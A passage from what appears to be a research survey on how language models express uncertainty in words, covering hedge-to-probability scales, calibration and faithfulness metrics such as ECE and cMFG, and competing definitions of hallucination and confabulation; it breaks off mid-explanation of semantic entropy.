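
Specialists can set the scale for their own field. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) ranks hedged findings by how certain they sound, then converts the ranking to probabilities with an S-shaped curve. Two radiologists set the curve by giving values for "less likely" and "most likely" in ten example sentences each. This method needs few expert judgements, but the whole scale depends on two people.

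Another option is to collect ratings of many sentences and train a program to predict them. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), four chatbots wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and crowdworkers rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a small language model, the "mapper", to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points. GPT-5 was off by about 14 points when asked directly for a rating, and by about 17 when given an earlier prompt for scoring decisiveness, whose designers had checked it against only 18 phrases. The mapper took about a second to score a benchmark, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

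However, the mapper had an advantage because it learned from ratings collected in the same survey. Tao and colleagues also removed ratings far from the average for a sentence's intended level of confidence, leaving 12,762 of the original 50,000. A program could therefore do well just by recognising the intended level. The result is good evidence that the mapper reproduces this cleaned-up scale, but weaker evidence that it predicts what an ordinary reader would think.

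Model judges can handle any phrase in any context, but they interpret hedges somewhat differently from people. Petridis and colleagues had 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, assign probabilities to eleven expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people but gave most of the hedges higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. A judge with this bias would rate hedged text as more confident than it sounds to readers, and so exaggerate any overconfidence.

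A judge's own knowledge can also distort the score. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belém and co-authors in which models gave the same hedge a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they believed. The effect was much larger in models than in people. A judge that knows the right answers will tend to read more confidence into them, which makes the text's expressed confidence seem to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than it does. An evaluator can reduce this risk by replacing the answer with a placeholder, so that the judge sees only "It is probably X".

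### When readers disagree about a hedge

All of these methods can produce a single number that few readers would choose. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", but averaging them gives 50%, which matches neither reading. Removing unusual ratings makes the average look more reliable but doesn't resolve the disagreement among readers.

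Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities rather than a single number. They use beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 determined by two numbers, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the curve gets narrower as α + β grows. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), a broad hump centred on 50%, while "a fifty-fifty chance" would be a spike at 50%. With a single number, both phrases would be recorded as 50% and this difference would be lost.

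To calculate ECE, Wang and colleagues spread each answer across several bins in proportion to the distribution for its phrase. Suppose a model writes "maybe" on every answer and is right exactly half the time. If "maybe" has a fixed value of 50%, the model's ECE is 0. If it has a Beta(2, 2) distribution and the bins are very narrow, the ECE is the average distance between a reading and 50%, which is 3/16, or about 0.19. The same answers with "a fifty-fifty chance" would still score 0, because that phrase's distribution is all at 50%. With a fixed value, ECE measures whether the model uses "maybe" correctly on average, but with a distribution, ECE also includes the error of a reader who takes "maybe" to mean 70% and trusts the answers too much.

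A beta distribution cannot describe every disagreement. Petridis and colleagues report that people split over what probability "possible" conveys, with one group near zero and another near 50%. No beta curve has peaks in both places, so the fitted curve would hide the split.

Several hedges in one sentence also interact, as in "I think it may be Paris, though I'm far from sure". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore fit a distribution to the whole statement. They score it with a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, which despite its name compares the wording with the truth, not with the model's own certainty:

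Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

The updated distribution is Beta(α + 1, β) if the claim is right and Beta(α, β + 1) if it is wrong. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the update moves the distribution. A large divergence means the truth would surprise readers who largely agreed.

The formula can favor ambiguous wording whether a claim is right or wrong. Suppose two statements both convey 80% confidence on average, but readers mostly agree about the first, giving Beta(8, 2), and disagree widely about the second, giving Beta(0.8, 0.2). Lower scores are better. If the claim is wrong, the clear statement scores 1.80 and the ambiguous one 0.90. If it is right, they score 0.12 and 0.09. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by making its wording vaguer. Yeh and colleagues don't exploit this in their own system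 for rewriting answers, which adjusts the mean and aims to preserve the level of agreement.

### Hedges in seven languages

The most detailed evidence on readers' disagreement comes from Terranova and colleagues, who had GPT-5 mini answer exam questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, with varying degrees of confidence. In each language, ten native speakers read 80 answers (560 across all languages) and gave the lowest and highest probability that each answer seemed to express. The researchers then fitted a beta distribution to each expression of confidence, choosing the curve that best concentrated its probability inside the readers' intervals.

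| Language | Average interval | Expressions on which readers split into separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| English | 39–61% | 13.75% |
| French | 37–63% | 5% |
| German | 37–61% | 3.75% |
| Italian | 47–69% | 13.75% |
| Hindi | 39–68% | 12.5% |
| Japanese | 34–60% | 25% |
| Chinese | 41–66% | 1.25% |

Even a single reader's interval covered more than 20 points on average. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high values to the least confident expressions, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low values to the most confident ones. An evaluator who applied English values to Japanese text would therefore overstate how confident strong statements sound to Japanese readers. Some of the difference may come from the phrases themselves, because GPT-5 mini produced a separate set in each language and native speakers had not checked all of them beforehand.

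For 11.43% of the expressions, the readers' intervals formed two groups that did not overlap. In 8 of the 11 English cases, the smaller group was a single reader. In 8 of the 20 Japanese cases, it had at least two readers. One example translates as "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now." Some readers seem to have read this as near-zero confidence and others as low to moderate confidence. The researchers excluded six readers for answers that seemed careless, such as a minimum below 40% for a very confident expression. Some of those answers may have been sincere, so disagreement may be more common than these figures suggest.

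### Are hedges better calibrated than percentages?

In the multiple-choice part of the study, token probabilities were the best-calibrated signal and stated percentages the worst. Other tests seem to contradict this order:

| Test | Models | Questions | Signals, best calibrated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT | Trivia, short answers | Stated percentages, repeated answers |
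| Tao and colleagues, 2025 | Ten, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Hard factual questions, short answers | Repeated answers, hedges, stated percentages (on average) |
| Terranova and colleagues, 2026, main test | 23 open models, up to 32 billion parameters | Four options | Token probabilities, repeated answers, hedges, stated percentages |
| The same study, follow-up | Five open models, 8–12 billion parameters | No options given | Hedges, token probabilities |

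In both recent studies, repeated answers did better on average than hedges, and hedges did better than percentages, but the averages hide large differences between models. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues found that hedges had a lower ECE than percentages in seven of the ten models, while percentages did better in GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b, all from OpenAI. Hedges had the better AUROC in five models and percentages in the other five. In Claude Sonnet 4, hedges had an AUROC of 0.82 and percentages 0.49, no better than chance. In GPT-5, hedges had an AUROC of 0.53 and percentages 0.72. The 2023 result for ChatGPT may be another case of a model that does better with numbers.

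Those figures for hedges also depend on the prompt, which told the models to hedge when uncertain. When Tao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 the questions without that instruction, the ECE of its wording was 0.54 instead of 0.20. Most people don't give a chatbot such an instruction, so the higher figure is closer to what they get.

Token probabilities fell behind hedges in the follow-up because they measured something different. The answers had no option letter, so Terranova and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the words in each answer, which partly measures how predictable the phrasing is. Neither signal was good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with both AUROCs about 0.56. The models were right only about a quarter of the time, and when nearly every answer is overconfident, the signal that gives lower confidence gets the better ECE, even if it is no better at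 finding errors.

Terranova and colleagues scored hedges with the distribution version of ECE, which can count vagueness as error, but used single numbers for the other signals. Hedges still beat percentages, although this difference may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Long answers need a separate confidence value for each claim. A model writing a biography may have high confidence in the subject's profession and low confidence in the birth date, and a single score would not show which to check. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, scored biographies of 500 people claim by claim. They used the model Claude 2 to divide each biography into claims, discard the subjective ones and check the rest against Wikipedia. Claude 2 also assigned the confidence values, copying any percentages in the text and estimating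 the value of each hedge from a short list of phrases that people had rated. The researchers then pooled all the claims to calculate accuracy and ECE.

Suppose the lighthouse's opening year and height are right but the keeper left in 1979, not 1984. The table scores the original paragraph and two alternatives without hedges. The second alternative ends with a blanket disclaimer, "Some of these details may be wrong", which the evaluator treats as 67% confidence in every claim.

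| Version | Confidence in the three claims | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hedges | 100%, 75%, 50% | +8 points | 0.10 | 1 |
| No hedges | 100%, 100%, 100% | +33 points | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 67%, 67%, 67% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

The disclaimer removes the overconfidence but does not help the reader find the error. Assigning the disclaimer a different value would change the overconfidence and the Brier score, but the AUROC would stay at 0.5 because every claim would still have the same confidence. Hedging on every response is strictly a failure of discrimination, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call it a calibration failure.

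The software may also mishandle the disclaimer at the first step. If it discards the sentence as uncheckable, the third version scores the same as the second. If it counts "Some of these details may be wrong" as a fourth claim, and a true one, accuracy rises from 67% to 75%. Published scores are hard to compare unless evaluators explain how they treat disclaimers.

The score also depends on how the software splits sentences into claims. "It is probably a 32-metre granite tower" contains one claim about height and another about material, and "probably" could apply to either or both. Splitting a sentence into more claims gives it more weight in the pooled score. Vague claims can raise accuracy because they are easier to get right. Band and colleagues trained a model to express its confidence, and they attribute part of its high accuracy on biographies to claims that were less precise but still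 correct.

### Judging a text by what a reader can forecast

Band and colleagues' main method gets probabilities from a reader instead of converting hedges into numbers. They take a trivia question and ask a model to write a paragraph on the subject. A reader then sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability for each possible answer without using outside knowledge. They define the text as calibrated if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. After reading about the lighthouse, for example, someone might give a 50% probability that 1984 was the keeper's last year. The reader takes account of disclaimers, combined hedges and alternative answers, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate rule for each.

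Band and colleagues also used this idea to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Another model first summarised many of Llama's attempts at the same paragraph, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They then trained Llama to imitate these summaries. Next, Llama received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer. The trained model had a much lower ECE than a version trained only to be factually correct, with similar or better accuracy. Results with human readers closely matched those with simulated readers. For the final evaluation, they used ECE instead of the logarithmic score because some readers gave the right answer a probability of zero, which makes the logarithmic penalty infinite.

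Readers interpret hedges differently, so a text that is calibrated for one reader may not be for another. The method also tests only the facts that someone asks about. In an example from the paper, the trained model writes about Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars, and says it is "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne was born in South Africa, so a reader who trusted the hedge would divide the probability between two wrong answers. The model uses "certain" only for the claim that Byrne had a profound impact on the sport, which is too vague to check.

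Models can also choose different details to write about, which makes them hard to compare. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore name the details that an answer must include, such as a film's director, release date and running time. They classify each detail as correct, incorrect or uncertain. To find out what a model knows, they ask about each detail separately five times and count it as unknown if all five answers are wrong. They told ten models, the newest from 2024, to write long answers and express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. None did so for more than 6% of the details it did not know.

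When the models did express uncertainty, it was usually about details that Yang and colleagues classed as known. But one right answer in five was enough for a detail to be classed that way. A model that is right only 20% of the time has good reason to hedge, yet Yang and colleagues would count the hedge as a mistake.

A newer approach has the model divide its own answer into claims. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list its claims with a percentage for each before writing the final text. The system then drops the doubtful claims and prints the confidence beside the rest, so an evaluator doesn't have to interpret hedges. Liu and Wang train confidence and accuracy in separate stages because rewarding both at once led the model to give everything high confidence. In the accuracy stage, a right claim adds 0.4 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including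 a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right.

After training, both measures improved on FactBench, a set of varied requests for information. ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 46% to 66%, but the percentages became a slightly worse guide to the remaining errors, as ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676.

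## Do a model's words match its own confidence?

A model's words match its own confidence only loosely. Comparing a text's hedges with an answer key shows whether the text sounds as certain as it is accurate. Researchers can also compare the wording with the model's own certainty in what it wrote, called intrinsic confidence. Faithful calibration is the agreement between wording and intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on this measure, where 1 is perfect and a model that never hedges can score 0.5.

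Faithful calibration means that a model's words match its own confidence, while calibration against the facts means that they match how often it is right. Suppose a model answers "Lisbon" 95 of the 100 times it is asked a question, but answers it gives this consistently are right only 75% of the time. "It is almost certainly Lisbon" is then faithful, because the model nearly always gives that answer, but it is overconfident. "It is probably Lisbon" fits the facts but understates the model's own confidence. No wording can meet both standards unless the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

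An evaluator can measure faithfulness for a single answer, whereas measuring calibration against the facts requires a set of answers. Faithfulness can also be measured without an answer key, so it works for questions that nobody has settled. Some researchers use "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

### Scoring the match

The score for one answer is

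faithfulness = 1 − mean of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence| over the claims in the answer

where decisiveness is how certain each claim sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, illustrate it with a sentence about Barack Obama: "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". With some invented values, the calculation is:

| Claim | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
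|---|---|---|---|
| Obama is an American politician | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Obama was born in 1961 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

The mean gap is 0.225, so the score is 0.775. "Possibly" is too weak for a date that the model gives nine times out of ten. Without "possibly", the date might have a decisiveness of 0.95, and the score would rise to 0.95. The score doesn't depend on whether Obama was really born in 1961, so it would be the same if the model had written 1963 and given that year just as consistently. The score also penalises too much hedging and too little equally, so it doesn't show which is the problem.

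A plain average of these scores is misleadingly high for a model that is usually confident. Suppose a model never hedges, and has an intrinsic confidence of 1.0 in 90 of its 100 answers and 0.2 in the other ten. Its average faithfulness is 0.92, although it gives no warning about the ten doubtful answers. Researchers therefore use conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into bins, usually ten, by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. A model that never hedges has a faithfulness of 0.95 in the top bin, 0.05 in the bottom bin and values in between elsewhere, so its cMFG is 0.5.

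A cMFG score above 0.5 is not enough to show that a model hedges more when it is less sure. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence, but their formula gives that result only when the wording is always at an extreme of the scale. A model that called every claim "about even", with a decisiveness of 0.5, would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. Wording picked at random from the whole range would score 0.67. An evaluator therefore also needs the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

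Empty bins can also lower the score. If a model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1, its answers fill only four of the ten bins, so perfect wording would score 0.4 if the software counted empty bins as zero. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, instead put an equal number of answers in each bin and weight each bin by the range of confidence it covers. Their version, cMFG\*, ignores levels of confidence that the model never has, but it gives unvarying wording an even higher score. If a model's confidence in single-claim answers runs from 0.5 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.75 scores about 0.88.

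### Estimating a model's own confidence

Intrinsic confidence has to be estimated, usually by sampling repeated answers. Liu and colleagues had each model answer a question 20 more times, and a second model judged whether each new answer supported the original claim. If the claim is that someone was born in 1961, and 18 answers give that year while two give another, the confidence is 0.9. An answer that doesn't mention the birth year counts as half a supporting answer. If six of 20 short biographies give 1961 and the other 14 leave the year out, the confidence is 0.65, even though no biography contradicts the claim. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions, which would make it 1.0.

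Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate. If a model would repeat a claim half the time in the long run, the share of 20 answers that repeat it will differ from 50% by about 9 points on average. Even perfectly chosen wording would therefore score about 0.09 lower because of sampling error.

Gani and colleagues get a second estimate from token probabilities, using a method called DeepConf. It averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens at each point in the text. The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other four then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. They divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1 to get a score from 0 to 1. They chose 8 based on the range of values in early tests, so a score of 0.7 doesn't represent a 70% probability. Five equally likely tokens, with 20% each, would still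 score 0.2.

A third method uses the model's internal states, the numbers its network computes while choosing each token. Gani and colleagues use these to find which parts of one reasoning step relate to the next, and combine the token probabilities accordingly. They then average each step's result with the running estimate from the earlier steps, giving the new result a weight of 40% and the running estimate 60%. If the running estimate is 0.9 and the next step has a confidence of 0.5, the new estimate is 0.74, so a step worded with 50% confidence would look too hesitant.

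These methods also need different kinds of access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can collect repeated answers, but internal states are normally available only for models that anyone can download.

Gani and colleagues applied all three to the same text. They studied reasoning models and scored each step of the written reasoning separately. Rerunning the model from the start would produce different steps each time, so they kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how often the continuation agreed with the original step. The table shows the average cMFG\* on five sets of questions for two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-8B (a small model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

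| Estimate of intrinsic confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.66 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B looks more faithful on the first two estimates and slightly less faithful on the third. Scale alone doesn't explain this disagreement. Across whole chains of reasoning, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 for token probabilities but only 0.10 for repeated continuations, and dividing by a number other than 8 would hardly change a ranking. Token probabilities partly reflect the phrasing, which may be why they follow the hedges most closely.

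Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single level of certainty for its words to match. A claim that a model is faithful is therefore incomplete without the method used to estimate its confidence. The choice of method can also make models look more faithful. Liu and colleagues estimated confidence from repeated answers after dropping other methods because they agreed poorly with decisiveness.

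### Asking models to be faithful

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten sets of questions. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded almost certain even when their repeated answers to the same question disagreed. With the best of four simple instructions for each question set, such as one to hedge when uncertain, the averages were between 0.50 and 0.62. Even so, for 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness and average confidence were at most weakly correlated across question sets and instructions (−0.22 to 0.23).

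Their own method, MetaFaith, uses longer instructions written by another language model. The most effective version describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. One such prompt assigns numbers to phrases, from "almost certain (0.92)" to "almost no chance (0.07)". On questions about little-known people and works, GPT-4o mini's cMFG rose from 0.57 with a simple instruction to 0.75. When the researchers removed the statements about self-awareness and kept the advice on hedges, the score still reached 0.68 or 0.69. In the four models they tested this way, the advice on hedges alone accounted for about half to four fifths of the improvement.

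They also report that two methods for improving calibration against the facts made wording much less faithful, with cMFG scores between 0.10 and 0.29. The lowest scores are suspicious because, for answers with a single claim, cMFG can't fall below 0.2 if every bin contains answers, even when the wording is as unfaithful as possible. Empty bins may therefore explain much of the drop.

Models might instead use hedges consistently, but not with their usual meanings. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, a reader who knew this could still tell how confident it was. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it, again using repeated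 answers to measure confidence.

The average confidence behind each hedge was fairly stable within a set of questions but changed between sets. When GPT-5's average for a hedge was calculated from part of one set, it differed by about 0.11 from the model's confidence in other sentences with that hedge in the same set, and by 0.26 from its confidence in sentences with that hedge in a different set. A reader who learned from GPT-5's history answers how confident it is when it uses "likely" could be badly misled by its chemistry answers.

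Different hedges also had similar averages. The standard deviation of the averages was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If GPT-5's mean was 0.8, the standard deviation would be about 0.13, or 13 points. By comparison, the values for "about even" and "almost certain" in the MetaFaith prompt are 41 points apart.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another. But much of this consistency came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't change for the small Qwen3-1.7B. So for most of these models, whether the model hedges is more informative than which hedge it uses.

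A MetaFaith-style prompt made the hedges harder to tell apart. The standard deviation of the hedges' averages fell from 22% to 15% of the mean in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 29% to 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet cMFG scores improved. Both results would follow if the prompt made models hedge more often but no more selectively. A model that always sounds half-sure scores 0.75 on cMFG, as high as GPT-4o mini scored with the MetaFaith prompts.

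The prompts did not make reasoning models more faithful either. Gani and colleagues found that the average cMFG\* hardly changed under any of the three estimates of confidence, although accuracy often improved. DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 63% to 77%, while its faithfulness stayed at about 0.78 or 0.79 by the internal-states estimate.

### The case for hedging instead of abstaining

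Yona and colleagues want models to express doubt more often and withhold fewer answers, because a model can't fully separate its errors from its correct answers, as their simulation of withheld answers illustrated. For example, a model might have 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and get 60 of them right. To avoid the 40 errors by abstaining, it would have to decline all 100 questions, because its confidence is the same for each. If it hedges, it can give all 100 answers with a warning that each may be wrong. The reader, who can usually judge better than the model how much an error would matter, can then decide whether to rely on them.

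They also argue that faithful wording is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors, because it requires only information about the model's own confidence, which can in principle be computed from the network. Recognising every error would require reliable information about the world. In their view, a model that can search the web still needs to detect its own uncertainty to judge when a search is worthwhile and how much to trust a page that contradicts it.

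As part of their proposal, Yona and colleagues would count only confident errors as hallucinations. They would call a wrong answer with a suitable hedge a "hypothesis". If a model had given the 100 answers above without hedges, adding the right hedge to each would reduce its hallucinations from 40 to 0, although the same 40 answers would still be wrong. A developer who adopts this definition should therefore also publish the number of wrong answers.

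### Errors that the model is sure of

Yona and colleagues accept that hedging can't warn readers about an error when the model is confident in it. They call such errors "honest mistakes", still count them as hallucinations, and say that only improving the model's knowledge will remove them.

DeepSeek-R1-8B's results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the problem could be large. The model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, yet its reasoning steps averaged 0.68 for decisiveness and 0.71 for confidence, as estimated from its internal states. Its cMFG\* was 0.76, compared with 0.79 on AIME, where it was right ten times as often. Its words matched its confidence about equally well on both tests, but on the exam that confidence was far too high.

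Decisiveness and confidence are averaged over the reasoning steps, while accuracy is measured on the final answers. A chain of mostly correct steps can end in a wrong answer, so the 62-point gap on the exam doesn't mean the model was overconfident by 62 points. Still, a reader who took the assured tone of the reasoning as a sign that the answer was right would usually be misled.

This exposes a gap in the argument for hedging. A model may be able to word its answers faithfully without being calibrated against the facts, but the wording is useful only if the model is calibrated in that way too. The 100 hedged answers were useful because about 60 of them were right. If only ten had been right, the same hedge would have been just as faithful but would have misled anyone who trusted it. Evaluators therefore need to measure both kinds of calibration. When the two conflict, someone deciding whether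 to act on an answer needs to know how often such answers are right. The model's tendency to repeat itself matters only as a clue to that.

### Whether users want hedges

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid hedging if users prefer decisive answers and take doubt as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative writing, where invention is welcome. They add that a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code in a long answer without hedging the rest.

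That would make hedges less annoying, but if users still choose the more confident of two chatbots, a company that adds accurate hedges may lose customers to one that doesn't. People preferred the MetaFaith answers in 83% of comparisons, but the alternatives came from the same models with a simpler instruction to express uncertainty. People therefore liked one way of hedging better than another, but we don't know from this test whether they would have preferred an answer without hedges.

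### Imitated doubt

A model might also learn to sound doubtful without using any information about its own confidence. Yona and colleagues call this a fundamental risk and give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. That model could score well on faithfulness, because models tend to be less sure about rare things. But its wording wouldn't match its confidence when it is confident about a rare subject or unsure about a famous one.

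Gani and colleagues found a possible case of imitation. They compared two ordinary chat models with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with confidence estimated from the models' internal states.

| Model | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|---|
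| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary version | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary version | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning version | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions wrote about ten times as much and included more hesitation and self-questioning, but their confidence was no lower. They seem to have learned the cautious style of their training text. But the scoring may exaggerate the effect, because the judge rated the decisiveness of every step, including steps that make no claim. In an example in the judge's instructions, a pair of questions scores 0.011. A step such as "Should I check the second case?" would probably score very low too, even though it may just be part of working carefully.

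Faithfulness scores alone can't rule out imitation. A better test is to change a model's internal confidence and see whether its wording changes too. Kumaran and colleagues tested abstention this way, and a similar experiment would show whether hedging depends on the same internal signal.

Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed set of examples for teaching a model to hedge goes out of date as the model learns. If an example teaches the model to write "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have.

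Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, avoid this by comparing the model's stated confidence with its current answers. During training, the model writes several responses to each question and gives a percentage confidence for every sentence. It earns a reward when each percentage is close to the share of its sampled responses that agree with that sentence. It also earns rewards for correct answers and for calibration against the facts.

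The model then predicts what share of its percentages will turn out to be faithful. When a response is more faithful than the average for that question, an accurate prediction strengthens the training signal for faithfulness, multiplying it by

2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 80% and the actual share is 60%, the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicts 100% and the actual share is 20%, the multiplier is 1.36. The researchers report that this improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, without loss of accuracy. They also say prompts such as MetaFaith bring only modest gains and reduce accuracy. Five of the six MetaFaith authors co-wrote the new paper, but their earlier paper reported that accuracy largely held up.

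After this training, a second model replaces the percentages with hedges suited to the reader and the subject. Imitation is less of a concern here because the second model is given the percentage and doesn't have to detect doubt itself. Imitation could still arise earlier, since the first model might learn to predict its own consistency from surface features of the question, such as a rare name.

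## Which wrong answers are confabulations?

Whether a wrong answer counts as a confabulation depends on the definition, and two of the leading tests rely on opposite signs. One counts an error as a confabulation if the model gives a different answer when asked the same question again. The other requires that the model never answer the question correctly, however it is worded. Both are meant to identify cases where a model lacked a fact and made something up, but neither can directly detect that the fact is missing.

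### What researchers mean by "hallucination"

Most researchers treat confabulation as a kind of hallucination, a word whose meaning has shifted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers who studied automatic summaries then used it for any statement that the source document doesn't support, even a true one. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, it came to mean a fluent statement that is false about the world.

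These meanings can conflict. Suppose a user gives a model a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that this reply is a hallucination by the standards of summarisation, because it contradicts the source, but not by those of general question answering, because it is true. They propose that every test should specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

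Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, counted how often researchers use each meaning. They read 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025.

| What the paper calls a hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
| A confident error | 35% |
| Output that is unfaithful to a source | 21% |
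| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

The choice of definition affects how many answers count as hallucinations. If a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "I'm not sure, but maybe Sydney", it has hallucinated according to the most common definition but not according to the one that requires confidence. Kim and colleagues favour the stricter definition, as Yona and colleagues do, because a confident error gives the reader no reason to check it. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 people who had each been first author on a paper on hallucination. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

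### Rival meanings of "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" comes from psychiatry, where it describes patients who produce false memories without meaning to deceive anyone. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confabulation* that some people prefer it to "hallucination" because it doesn't imply that a language model has senses. They define it in unusually positive terms, as an impulse to turn incomplete information into a coherent story. In three sets of conversations, they found that hallucinated replies read more like stories than truthful replies did.

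NIST, the US standards agency, defines confabulation broadly. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the term for confidently stated false content that may mislead users, and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial name. The term also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the model's earlier output. This definition suits a list of risks for companies to manage, but it doesn't help an evaluator tell one kind of error from another.

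*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025) uses "confabulation" for any scientific text that is fluent, plausible and false. Its test contains 1,001 answers that people wrote on a Reddit science forum, into which a language model inserted errors such as "RNA" in place of "DNA". The model was told to falsify the text, so these errors are not evidence of gaps in its knowledge. The test measures how well other models can find them.

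*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) counts a wrong answer as a confabulation only if it falls outside the range of plausible answers to the question, as an invented institution or mechanism does. It classifies calling Sydney the capital of Australia as a "factual error within frame" instead. The definition of confabulation closely follows what Marín's method can detect. The method compares numerical representations of the question and the answer, and the representations of "Sydney" and "Canberra" are almost the same.

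The most influential technical definition comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They call a claim a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. In their example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. The model sometimes answers "G12C", which is right, and sometimes "G12D", which is wrong. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes every time because its training data contained a common misconception. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, still uses the term in this sense.

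### How semantic entropy works

Arbitrary answers should vary, so Farquhar and colleagues measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They first ask the model the same question ten times, using a setting that lets it sometimes choose less likely words.

They then group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together when the question is about the capital of France, although "Paris" by itself would imply nothing. They use a second language model, GPT-3.5, to judge whether one answer implies another.

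Finally, they calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

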